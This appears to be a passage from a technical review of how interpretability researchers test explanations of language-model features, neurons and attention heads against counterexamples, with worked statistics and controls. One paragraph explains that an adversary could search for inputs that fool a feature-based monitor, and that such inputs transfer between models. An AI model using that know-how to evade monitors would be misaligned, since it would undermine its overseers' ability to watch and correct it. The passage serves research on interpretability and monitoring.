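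The researchers then checked whether the edits had changed the language model's own representation of the text. They trained simple classifiers called linear probes on the model's internal state to detect a broad property, such as whether a headline concerned business. After the edits, the probes missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often. In the first version, GPT-4.1-mini compared the model's summaries before and after one-token replacements and found no significant difference in 95% to 100% of cases. Li and colleagues conclude that the edits mostly affect the SAE features and leave the model's representation of the text largely intact.

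That conclusion is reasonable for the broad properties, but the features are usually narrower. One edit changed the headline "Federated sales decline in August" to "Federated defenses decline in August". This raised the overlap between its features and those of a sports headline from 27% to 61%. "Defenses" is a word from sports reporting, so part of this increase may be correct. A probe for business news could give the same answer for the original and edited headlines even though their meanings differ.

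Edits that leave the described content in place are better counterexamples. Li and colleagues took a feature that responds to words such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell", and a sentence in which a man hurls a radio. Replacing "several" with "Mesozoic" earlier in the sentence silenced the feature at "hurled". But the search targeted only that position, and the feature had also been active on other words in the sentence. The edit therefore produced a missed activation only if it silenced the feature on those words too.

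Ordinary edits affected individual features much less. When GPT-4.1-mini replaced one word with a synonym, the sets of active features before and after the edit overlapped by only 66% to 73%, but none of the chosen features switched on or off. The chosen features were the strongest and weakest on each text, so other active features may have changed. For the strongest features, at least, the failures came from replacements a writer would be unlikely to make.

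### Does a nonsensical string refute an explanation?

Suppose a feature labelled "references to coffee" fires on a string of broken words and punctuation that has nothing to do with coffee. Researchers disagree about whether this counts against the label.

One view is that an explanation covers only the text that the model will process in use, so a label written from web pages is not meant to predict what happens on strings that nobody writes. Graham and colleagues prefer fluent inputs for related reasons. Such inputs are more likely to occur when people use the model, and they reveal patterns that are more likely to generalise. Including thousands of optimised strings in a test also makes its precision or recall a poor measure of how often the label fails in normal use.

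The opposing view is that odd inputs show what a component computes. In ordinary text, the thing that activates a component nearly always appears with other things, and an unnatural string can separate them, as "example f.ie." did. A model can also meet text that differs from the text used to explain its components. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) warns that a feature interpreted on text where gender and profession are correlated may function differently where they are not. Templeton and colleagues argue that findings have to hold on unfamiliar inputs if interpretability is to show whether a model will be safe in use. They were encouraged that their SAEs, trained only on text, also worked on images, but call this observation very preliminary.

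Both views can be right about different claims. Under the strict reading, an explanation applies only to inputs in a set Q, so a string outside Q can't refute it.

| Range claimed (Q) | Possible use of the explanation | Does the coffee string refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Text like that in a stated collection | describing how the model handles encyclopedia articles | no, unless such strings occur in the collection |
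| Anything a user might enter | a monitor that raises an alarm when the feature fires | yes, if someone could find and enter the string |
| Every possible string | a full account of what activates the feature | yes |

Such strings are rare in ordinary text, but this doesn't protect a monitor, because a user may search for them deliberately. Li and colleagues found that texts optimised against one model also changed the active features in another, though less strongly, so the user may not need access to the monitored model. If a label doesn't state which inputs it covers, its author can present it as a description of the component and then, when a counterexample appears, say that it was only about normal text.

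A tester should check that the string doesn't fit the label before arguing about the range. Cardoso and colleagues had three raters judge optimised texts for 60 SAE features on a scale from 1 (no recognisable pattern) to 5 (the feature's pattern is obvious). Texts with higher activation got higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.645 for texts from plain gradient search, and nearly all the texts that activated a feature more than any known example were interpretable. A fluency penalty didn't improve the ratings. Most of the strongly activating gibberish therefore contained the feature's usual pattern in a strange setting, which supports the label. However, the raters had first seen an explanation and examples of each feature, which probably made the pattern easier to find.

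Weaker activations were harder to interpret. Some SAE features point in similar directions, so a text can weakly activate one feature merely by activating others. With a threshold of zero, such a text counts as an unexpected activation even though it provides little evidence about the feature's main trigger. If testers report the activation and cross-entropy of each counterexample, readers can apply a higher threshold or consider a narrower range of text.

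## Hand-built tests of attention heads

Researchers usually explain an attention head by its effect on the output rather than by the texts on which it fires. The explanation has to cover both which earlier tokens get the most weight and how the copied information changes the model's prediction, so a counterexample can contradict either part.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, illustrate both with the prompt "All's fair in love and". The earlier layers of GPT-2 Small tend to predict "love" again. Head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero) looks back at "love" and lowers its logit, the score that the model turns into a probability. In an invented version with only two candidates, "love" has a logit of 5 and "war" a logit of 4.5. The probability of "war" is then

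e^4.5 / (e^4.5 + e^5) ≈ 0.38.

If the head lowers the logit of "love" by 1.5, the probability of "war" rises to 0.73.

McDougall and colleagues describe the head as performing copy suppression, which means it attends to an earlier token that the model is about to repeat and makes the repetition less likely. Three kinds of behaviour would contradict this explanation.

| What the head does | What it contradicts |
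|---|---|
| gives "love" almost no weight although the model is about to repeat it | where the head looks |
| gives most weight to "fair", which the model is not about to predict | where the head looks |
| looks at "love" but doesn't lower its logit | what the head writes |

### The copy-suppression head on ordinary text

Researchers had already found head 10.7 in a study of sentences with two names, where it lowers the logit of the correct name. They labelled it a "negative name mover". That label was too narrow, because McDougall and colleagues found that the head also suppresses repeats of "Adobe" and "cocaine" in ordinary web text. They claim that copy suppression is the head's main role across the full range of GPT-2's training text.

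The researchers first used the model's weights to check the two halves of the explanation. For 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, the token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. For 96%, when the model predicts the token, the head attends to that token more than to any other. These calculations use idealised inputs, so the researchers also ran the head on web text. In 78% of the cases where the head gave an earlier token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten it suppressed most.

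The main test removes everything the head does except copy suppression. At each position, the researchers kept only what the head copied from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was most strongly predicting, and only the part that lowered those tokens' own logits. They replaced the rest with averages. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved, using the KL divergence

D = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i),

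where p_i is the normal probability of token i and q_i its probability after the change. The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is

1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(whole head replaced by its average).

The procedure preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the output, which accounts for most of the head's influence. But it also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads, so 76.9% is less impressive than it would be if unrelated heads scored near zero.

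The share also depends on the measure. It was 82% for the average change in loss but 45% for the average absolute change. The head made the prediction worse almost as often as better, so increases and decreases in loss partly cancel in the first average. KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely tokens. If removing the head raises the correct token's probability from 0.001 to 0.002, the loss falls by 0.69, but the KL divergence can be as small as 0.0003.

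The test left the attention weights unchanged for the tokens it kept, so it only weakly tested the explanation of where the head attends. In a stricter version, the researchers recalculated the weights using only the model's current predictions, and the share fell to 25%. It rose to 61% after they included related word forms and fitted two adjustments for each token in the vocabulary. The explanation is therefore better supported for what the head writes than for where it attends.

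Some of the remaining cases suggest a broader label. After "prisons", the head may suppress "prison" most, and after "Wrap" it may suppress "wrapping". These are counterexamples to "suppresses the token it looks at" but not to "suppresses that word and its relatives". The head hardly suppresses function words such as "of" and "the", which are exceptions under either label. The worst failures of the stricter test mostly involved capitalised words. McDougall and colleagues think the head was still performing copy suppression in those cases and the test failed to recognise it.

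The label also doesn't explain why such a head exists. One proposal is that it corrects earlier heads that copy too readily. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found similar suppression in a small model trained to sort lists, but there the suppressing head works in parallel with the copying head and can't receive that head's output. This makes correction a less likely purpose, at least in that model.

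### Sentences with two names

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) was the first study to label head 10.7. It studies how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and attributes this to a circuit, a group of components that together perform a task. According to the paper, the circuit's 26 attention heads find the names, remove any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. Three groups of heads perform most of these steps.

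| Heads | Where they look | What they write |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | from the second "John" to the first | a signal that the name is a repeat, and its position |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | from the last word to the second "John" | a signal that steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | from the last word to "Mary" | a higher logit for "Mary" |

If the model relies on repetition to rule out John, repeating Mary as well should make it predict Mary less reliably. Wang and colleagues wrote prompts with an extra sentence in the middle, such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names appeared twice. In the comparison prompts, the extra sentence was about John. The logit difference below is the logit of the correct name minus that of the wrong one.

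| Extra sentence | Average logit difference | Model prefers the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| About John | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| About Mary | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The explanation predicted which extra sentence would cause mistakes, and the control shows that extra text alone did not cause them. This result is better evidence for the explanation than more prompts on which the model succeeds, because many other explanations would also predict success. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

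This result also counts against the procedure. Removing every repeated name leaves no name, so a model that followed the procedure literally would have to guess and would be wrong about half the time. But GPT-2 preferred the correct name in 76.6% of cases.

### Success where the procedure should fail

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined this success using 200 prompts of each kind. One variant adds that "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so her name appears twice. In another it appears three times. They tested the full model and the isolated circuit, where they replaced the contributions of all other heads and paths with averages.

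| Prompt | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, isolated circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Mary once | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Mary twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

When Mary appears twice in the prompt, the model assigns her name a probability of about 89% relative to John's. This figure is calculated from a logit difference of 2.12, as 1/(1 + e^−2.12), so it isn't directly comparable with the share of prompts that Wang and colleagues counted.

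The isolated circuit did even better than the full model because of how researchers isolate it. The original prompts repeat only John, so the circuit includes a path from the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads but none from a second "Mary". The averages replace the signal that Mary is repeated, so the circuit always suppresses John. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking", after the second mention of the subject. A researcher who tested only the isolated circuit might conclude that the explanation generalises very well, even though isolating the circuit removed the difficulty from the test.

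In the full model, the heads mostly keep their roles. The model also uses all 26 for the new prompts, adding 10 or 20 connections from the repeated mentions of Mary to the original 110. The duplicate-token heads detect both repeated names, and S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between them. Two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, still attend mainly to John, which helps explain why the model usually succeeds. Head 2.2, which passes information from each token to the next, favours whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is Mary.

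The counterexample therefore refutes the step "remove all repeated names" more clearly than it refutes the descriptions of the individual heads. The heads suppress repeated names to different degrees, and Mary usually keeps the higher logit. Nainani and colleagues leave to future work the details of how the model chooses between the two names.

### Details that the first explanation missed

The S-inhibition heads receive a signal about the position of the repeated name. Wang and colleagues expected it to encode mainly the distance between the two mentions. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) found SAE features suggesting that the signal instead records whether the name first appeared before or after "and".

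They tested this without the SAE, by replacing the output of the attention layers that contain the induction heads with their output on an altered prompt. One altered prompt had different names and extra text at the start and between the two mentions of the name, but kept the name on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the logit difference, measured against setting the output to zero. Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%. Under the distance explanation, the second change should have preserved more than the first, because "alongside" leaves the distance unchanged.

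Name movers also depend on signals that their label doesn't describe. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced which signals cause name mover 9.9 to look at the correct name. When that name comes second, the head receives a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". When it comes first, the head receives more general cues about sentence structure instead. The head copies the right name in both cases, so the difference contradicts a claim about how the head finds the name but not the label "name mover". A language model wrote these descriptions, and the researchers call them suggestive rather than conclusive.

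The mistakes GPT-2 makes on ordinary two-name prompts are a harder test. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found 884 mistakes in 100,000 prompts. The original circuit gave the model's answer on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Circuits found by automatic methods reproduced 11% to 42% of the mistakes. When the parts left out of the original circuit were replaced with activations from another prompt instead of averages, the circuit reproduced 40.6% of the mistakes but matched fewer of the correct answers.

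Zhang and colleagues then used an automatic search to restore omitted heads at particular positions. On new prompts, this raised the share of the model's mistakes that the circuit reproduced from 14% to 75%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind raised the share to at most 41%. Part of the missing influence came from the object being given. When the researchers replaced the information at the object's position with information from a prompt about a snack, the circuit returned to the correct name in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced mistakes. The original procedure, which doesn't include the object, predicted the mistakes on prompts designed to cause them but explains few of the mistakes the model makes on other prompts.

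### Heads with several roles

A description can be right about one task and still miss most of what a head does. Kissane and colleagues looked at the ten sparse autoencoder (SAE) features most closely associated with each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads. Only 14 heads had ten closely related features, so they estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two unrelated jobs. The estimate depends on how people interpreted the features, and an SAE can learn misleading features.

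Tests on hand-built texts confirmed one case. Head 10.2 helps copy digits in sequences such as "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8" and complete the random-looking ends of web addresses. On both tasks, removing this head damaged the predictions more than removing any other head in its layer. Wang and colleagues had listed it as a backup name mover, which copies names when the main name movers are missing.

Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, also vary more in function than their label implies. In the sequence "A B … A", such a head attends from the second A to B and raises B's logit. Researchers usually identify these heads by testing them on random tokens repeated twice. In the two-name task, however, heads that pass this test mainly supply the position of the repeated name.

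Kissane and colleagues found that two induction heads in the same layer respond to different amounts of repetition. Head 5.5 gives about 0.7 of its attention to the expected token after a single repeated token. Head 5.1 gives less than 0.3, but over 0.7 once at least two tokens in a row match. The researchers then took passages of ordinary text with longer matches and changed one token so that only a single token still matched. Head 5.1's attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's stayed at 0.43. The label "induction head" therefore predicts attention that head 5.1 often doesn't give.

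In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues tested whether induction heads copy tokens or whole words. They gave Llama 2 7B a list of ten words followed by the start of a second list, which was a copy of the first, a translation of it, or a list of synonyms or antonyms. They also tried lists of nonsense tokens. Removing the heads that copy single tokens made nonsense copying fail, but the model could still translate. Removing a second group, which attends to the ends of words, made the model worse at producing translations, synonyms and antonyms but not at exact copying. With 32 token-copying heads removed, the model paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have repeated exactly.

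The repeated-random-token test could not have shown this, because random tokens have no meaning to copy. The division isn't perfect. Head 11.2 attends to both the next token and the end of the word, and the results of removing token-copying heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9B. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports a similar overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads, which carry information about the task shown in a prompt's examples. The two groups are mostly distinct, but heads in one tend to score highly on the test for the other.

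More recent results vary in how far they support fixed roles:

- *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) studied heads that fetch information from earlier in a text. Disabling the heads active at a particular step did far more damage than disabling an equal number from a fixed list of retrieval heads.
- *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) assigned roles from attention patterns and found that 77% to 87% of heads kept the same role across different samples of inputs.
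- *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) found that heads with strong induction-style attention on random sequences behaved similarly on well-formed inputs.

The speech result concerns only where the heads attend. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that measuring attention alone was worse at identifying the training examples that promote induction than measuring both attention and the head's output. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) used both criteria to check that its newly named "opinion heads" were not induction heads.

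### What hand-built tests add and what they cost

Like other contrast sets, hand-built prompts can include cases that an automatic score on existing text would probably miss, such as a prompt that repeats both names. They can also test one step of an explanation at a time, which matters for heads because a wrong account of a step can still predict the right answer.

GPT-5's description of the two-name circuit, printed in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), contains a mistake of this kind. GPT-5 described the S-inhibition heads as suppressing the wrong name's logit, but in the account by Wang and colleagues, these heads change where the name movers attend, which then affects the logits. A test that measured only the final answer would not distinguish these explanations. GPT-5 also referred to published work on the circuit, so success on this task can reflect a model's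 memory of the literature rather than its ability to investigate a head.

Hand-built tests also miss some counterexamples, because people test only the possibilities they think of. Wang and colleagues used 15 sentence templates with names, places and objects of one token each, which kept the positions aligned. This made the experiments manageable but helped hide the wider role of head 10.7, which McDougall and colleagues needed ordinary text to find. Automatic tools can suggest what to test by hand, as the SAE features did for "and".

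Testing attention heads by hand takes a lot of time. Kissane and colleagues had to inspect up to 1,440 features to cover one small model, while Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads. Wang and colleagues left out some checks of the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time. Swapping activations between prompts also requires many runs of the model and a suitable altered prompt for each comparison.

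Franco and colleagues avoided much of this work by tracing a circuit from a single run, without altered prompts. They checked the descriptions of the signals by having a language model judge whether each one fitted the signal's strongest examples more often than random examples. By this standard, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small were interpretable, but only 31% in Gemma 2 2B. Because the comparison used random examples, some descriptions that passed may still be too broad.

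## What finding a counterexample shows, and what finding none shows

A counterexample shows that something in the test is wrong, but not necessarily the explanation. A tester who calls a text a counterexample relies on the explanation, a firing threshold, and a judgement about whether the text fits the explanation, and any of these could be at fault. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem. A failed prediction shows that at least one of the assumptions behind it is false, but not which one.

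### The threshold, the wording or the explanation

The threshold matters most when activations are weak. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues built *FIND* (2023), a collection of more than 2,000 artificial functions that stand in for components, so that they would know the right description of each. One function scores a word from 0 to 1 by how strongly a language model associates it with road transport.

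| Word | Output | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 0.98 | as predicted | as predicted | as predicted |
| scooter | 0.54 | as predicted | as predicted | as predicted |
| bicycle | 0.41 | as predicted | as predicted | missed activation |
| train | 0.13 | unexpected activation | as predicted | as predicted |
| airplane | 0.001 | as predicted | as predicted | as predicted |

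The explanation "road transport" is correct by design, yet has a counterexample at two of these thresholds. With a threshold of zero, even "airplane" would be an unexpected activation. A tester who chose 0.3 after seeing the outputs would report no counterexamples, so testers should fix the threshold beforehand or report results at several. Oikarinen and colleagues also found it hard to choose one threshold that suits every neuron. Correlation needs no threshold because it uses the activations themselves.

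Whether an input counts as a counterexample can also depend on how the explanation is worded. GPT-4 experimented with the same function and described it as selective for "ground transportation vehicles". A train fits that description but not "road transport", so at a threshold of 0.3 it is a missed activation only under GPT-4's wording.

Huang and colleagues found an ambiguity in the explanation "years between 2000 and 2003". If the neuron doesn't activate on "2003", that is a counterexample only if "between" includes the end points. They chose to include them, and remarked that explanations often need their own explanations. They also left ambiguous sentences out of the tests, which is fair to the explanation but means that the scores apply only to clear cases. An explanation like "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s" allows exceptions, so contradicting it would take a count across many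 texts rather than a single example.

Sometimes a counterexample clearly shows that the explanation is wrong. GPT-4 explained one GPT-2 XL neuron as responding to "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one adjective, such as a "negligible" and a "drastic" impact on the economy. A drastic impact is clearly not minor, but the neuron's activations were about as high for the large changes as for the small ones, so no threshold would separate the two groups.

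A tester can often find the faulty assumption by checking each one separately. Repeating the test at several thresholds shows whether the counterexample depends on the threshold chosen. Asking a second person to judge whether the input fits the explanation, without seeing the activations, can show whether the counterexample depends on a generous or harsh reading of the explanation.

### Narrowing the explanation or adding a meaning

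If the explanation is at fault, the most natural response is to change it, which is justified when the new version predicts something the tester hasn't yet seen. For example, Huang and colleagues noticed that when the GPT-2 XL neuron labelled "days of the week" failed to fire on a day, the word "on" was missing before it. The neuron also fired consistently on internet platforms such as "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on". A revised explanation could be "a day of the week or an internet platform after 'on'". It predicts that the neuron will fire on "on Tuesday" and "on Twitter" but not on "Tuesday is", and each of these predictions could turn out to be wrong.

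Changing the label to "days of the week, except Thursday in sentences about groceries" would only make it fit the counterexample. The exception accounts for that one sentence and gives no information about any other.

Adding a second meaning is often reasonable, because many components are polysemantic. When Huang and colleagues read 100 explanations with unexpected activations, at least six involved opposites, such as "above" for an explanation about "below". Most of the rest involved inputs with a clear theme unrelated to the explanation. A second theme belongs in the explanation if it covers many texts and new texts on that theme also activate the component.

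A tester can make an explanation fit any counterexample by adding another "or" clause. If the tester does this after every failure, the explanation ends up as a list of the test texts. To guard against this, the tester can revise the explanation using half of the counterexamples and check it on the other half.

### Limiting the range or accepting an error rate

An author can also keep the explanation and restrict the inputs it covers, but a different explanation may then fit those inputs equally well. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* gives an example. A model translates "the doctor" into Spanish, which requires a gender, and one neuron makes it choose the masculine form. In the example's simplified training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so "fires on doctors" and "fires on men" make the same predictions, and neither has a counterexample. Only text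 unlike the training data can distinguish them, such as a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor.

If the neuron fires on that sentence, an author could keep the explanation "fires on doctors" by limiting it to text like the training data. But the explanation was meant to help find out whether the model infers gender from profession, and the limited version is too narrow for that. A restriction is justified if the explanation is still useful within the smaller range and there is a reason for the boundary other than the counterexample.

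An explanation with a stated error rate can be acceptable if the rate comes from a representative sample and is low enough for the intended use. A feature that is wrong about 1% of texts may be good enough for sorting a collection by subject but useless as an alarm for rare events. Suppose 100 of a million messages are harmful, and the feature fires on 90 of them and on 1% of the others. It raises about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct.

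*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) recommends setting numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that researchers can't quietly turn a failed claim into a weaker one. According to the paper, three of the project's most useful results came from thresholds that made failures unmistakable. The same practice would help here, because an author who writes down the range and the tolerable error rate in advance can't be accused of inventing them to escape a counterexample.

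### Giving up on the component

The last response to a counterexample is to conclude that the component is not a useful unit, because no short description will fit it. One failed label does not justify that conclusion, since the explainer may have made a mistake. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) separates features that no short description fits from explainer mistakes in a hand inspection of 200 random SAE features from Gemma 3 27B.

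| Top-activating examples | Neuronpedia label | Features |
|---|---|---|
| No coherent pattern | – | 155 (77.5%) |
| Coherent pattern | inaccurate | 22 (11%) |
| Coherent pattern | accurate | 23 (11.5%) |

A better label should help with the 22 features in the middle row. Rewriting the label probably won't help with the 155 in the top row, though their top examples might still share a pattern that people can't see. The sample comes from a single SAE with 262,000 features, so the shares may be quite different in other SAEs.

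The case for giving up is stronger if another unit works better. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the choice of neuron, feature or circuit is itself a hypothesis. They suggest testing it against neighbouring levels, for example by checking whether a group of neurons still carries the information after the most selective neuron is removed. They also cite evidence that separately trained SAEs can learn different individual features that occupy the same wider subspaces. Huang and colleagues reached a similar view of neurons after their single-neuron tests failed. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the relevant words accounted for 80% of the layer's effect.

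### What 300 clean texts rule out

Suppose a tester draws n texts at random and finds no counterexample. If the explanation is wrong about a share p of all such texts, the chance of a clean result is

(1 − p)^n.

The 95% upper limit is the value of p for which this chance is exactly 5%. Any higher error rate would have produced a counterexample more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

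p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

a formula that Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive for small medical trials. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the "rule of three". For 300 texts it gives 1%, and the exact formula gives 0.99%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications, as a reminder that zero cases so far doesn't mean zero risk. It gives the rule for samples of more than 30.

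| Random texts, no counterexample | Upper limit on the error rate (95%) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

The first row applies to tests with ten newly written texts. A feature that fires on all ten could still fail to fire on a quarter of similar texts.

The same formula shows how much text a rare error requires. For an error that occurs once in 100,000 texts, a 95% chance of meeting it at least once takes

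n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.00001) ≈ 299,600

texts. With only 300 texts the chance is 0.3%.

### Why a low error rate can mean very little

The 1% limit holds only for the kind of text the tester sampled. Finding no counterexamples in 300 Wikipedia passages sets no limit on how often they occur in computer code.

The tester also has to recognise a counterexample when one turns up. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to check how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before concluding anything from a report of none. If a language model judges whether each text fits the explanation and overlooks half of the counterexamples, the chance of finding none is (1 − p/2)^n, and the upper limit on p for 300 texts doubles to 2%.

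The biggest problem, as with plain accuracy, is that most random texts have nothing to do with the component. Suppose a feature fires on one text in 1,000, and its label describes another one in 1,000, with no overlap. The label is wrong about every text where the feature fires and every text it describes, but its error rate over all texts is only 0.2%. The chance that 300 random texts contain no counterexample is 0.998^300, or about 55%. Someone who found none could correctly conclude that the error rate is below 1%, even though the label is worthless.

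Measuring an explanation's precision and recall takes two separate samples. If the component fires on all of 300 random texts that fit the explanation, the explanation's precision is above 99% with 95% confidence. If 300 random texts that make the component fire all fit the explanation, its recall is above 99% with the same confidence. Activating texts are easy to collect, because a program can run 300,000 texts through the model and keep those on which the component fires. Finding 300 fitting texts is harder, since someone has to judge which texts fit. A tester can ask a language model to write them instead, but the result then applies only to the kind of text that model writes.

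### What a targeted search can and can't show

A targeted search tests texts where errors are likely, so it can find in 20 attempts a counterexample that random sampling would need 300,000 texts to find. It doesn't show how often the explanation fails in ordinary text, because the tester chose texts that were likely to cause errors. Three failures in 50 adversarial texts are consistent with an error rate in ordinary text of 5% or of one in a million.

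With enough attempts, a search may also find counterexamples to any explanation. For example, a search could allow 50 attempts at each of two kinds of counterexample and reject a feature after finding three of each, much like the search that rejected 248 supposed reasoning features. If a feature behaves as described on 90% of the test texts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least three failures in 50 attempts is 89%, and the chance of reaching three of both kinds is about 79%. The search would usually reject a feature that many researchers would call reliable. Reporting the number of attempts along with the number of counterexamples makes such a result much easier to judge.

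A failed targeted search is hard to interpret for the opposite reason. Perhaps the explanation is right, or perhaps the searcher wasn't good enough.

Finding no counterexample proves an explanation only if the search covers every possible input. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, did such a search for circuits that choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark. A program called a solver either proves that the circuit agrees with a short symbolic description on every prompt in a fixed set or returns a prompt on which they differ. For a circuit in a model the size of GPT-2, the circuit and the description agreed on all 1,280 prompts.

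The proof applies to a modified model, because Somani first removed the model's normalisation steps and replaced the circuit's attention heads with small programs. It also covers only the set, and Somani kept a counterexample from outside it. On a similar task with brackets, circuits with few heads were nearly always right but failed on some new prompts, and only a circuit with all 144 heads was exact.

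### The designs compared

The table assumes that a tester carries out each design competently.

| Design | Counterexamples it finds | Does it give a rate? | How natural are the inputs? | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random texts from one collection | both kinds, if common | yes, for that collection | natural | rare errors don't appear |
| Top-activating texts from several collections | unexpected activations | no | natural | activations may be much weaker in some collections |
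| Contrast sets | both kinds | only for the edits tried | mostly natural | an edit changes a second property |
| Close negatives (similar texts on which the component is silent) | only missed activations, where the explanation wrongly predicts firing | no, because the tester sets the proportions | natural | disputes over borderline texts |
| Texts written by a language model | mainly missed activations | only for that model's texts | fluent, but often typical cases | the texts don't have the intended property |
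| Numerical optimisation | mainly unexpected activations | no | often unnatural | the input may lie outside the range claimed |
| Hand-built prompts for attention heads | errors in where a head looks or what it writes | only for the templates used | natural but uniform | researchers test only what they think of |

No single design finds both kinds of counterexample, catches rare errors, and estimates an error rate. A sensible combination is to estimate the rate from a random sample of texts that fit the explanation and texts that activate the component, then run a targeted search for errors too rare to appear in that sample.

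### Running the search on a known case

To check how reliable a search is, the tester runs controls. These apply the same search to components whose function is known, once with the correct explanation and once with an explanation of another component. A good search rarely reports counterexamples in the first case and nearly always does in the second.

In an invented example, two searches each report counterexamples for 80% of published labels.

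| What the search was run on | Search A reports counterexamples | Search B reports counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Published labels | 80% | 80% |
| Known components, correct explanations | 5% | 75% |
| Known components, mismatched explanations | 95% | 95% |

Both searches give the same result on the published labels, 0.80, and only the controls distinguish them. Let s be the share of published labels that are wrong. For search A, 0.95s + 0.05(1 − s) = 0.80, so s ≈ 83%. For search B, 0.95s + 0.75(1 − s) = 0.80, so s = 25%.

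Wrong published explanations are usually harder to catch than mismatched ones, which are wrong about almost everything, but the calculation treats the two as equally easy to catch. A harder control changes a correct explanation slightly, for example from "road transport" to "transport".

The control also has to receive the same treatment as the real case. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) edits a direction inside a model to test claims about how models explain their own answers, and compares the effect with that of editing a direction computed from shuffled labels. In one comparison, the shuffled direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, although shuffling should have made it meaningless. In another, the controls had almost no effect, but their edits were less than half as large as the real one. A counterexample search has the same weakness if it includes fewer attempts to refute the mismatched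 explanations than the real ones.

### What controls leave open

Even when a labelling test passes such controls, its labels may not describe what the features do in the model. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) labelled each SAE feature in two small Pythia models with the next token most overrepresented when the feature fired. The labelling test correctly rejected all 16 meaningless features, such as random directions and scrambled copies of real features. The researchers then removed, one at a time, the 150 highest-scoring features in each of four layers to see whether the model became worse mainly at predicting the token in the label. This happened for 45% of the features they could evaluate, compared with 0.5% of similarly active control features. The other 55% contradict the claim that the feature helps the model predict that token, but not the weaker claim about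 when the feature fires.

A related control changes the model instead of the explanation. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, explanations of the resulting SAE features scored about as well on fuzzing as explanations of features from the trained model. The gap in scores was wider in the smallest models.

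Many of the random models' features fired on only one or a few different tokens. An explanation such as "the word 'the'" can be true of such a feature, and no search would find a counterexample, even though the model has learned nothing. Finding no counterexample is therefore evidence about when a component fires. To show that training produced the component, a researcher also needs a random model for comparison.

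### Benchmarks with known answers

A benchmark with known answers can measure how often a search misses an error. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes two ways to build one from real networks: compiling a simple program into a model's weights, or training a model so that its parts follow a chosen program.

*FIND* uses artificial functions, some with planted exceptions. One returns a country's capital unless the country is in South America. Others are numerical formulas that give a nearly constant value within a short interval. The interval can be as short as 5 in a range from −128 to 128, so 20 random test values would all miss it about two-thirds of the time.

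The best agent, based on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately, and it could overlook small exceptions. It tended to start with common words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal little about a function about arachnids. When Schwettmann and colleagues gave it ten words to start from, two of them related to the function, its success rate on functions about one or two subjects rose from 56% to 89%. But GPT-4 also reached 89% from those ten words without running any experiments, so for these functions good starting examples mattered more than the search.

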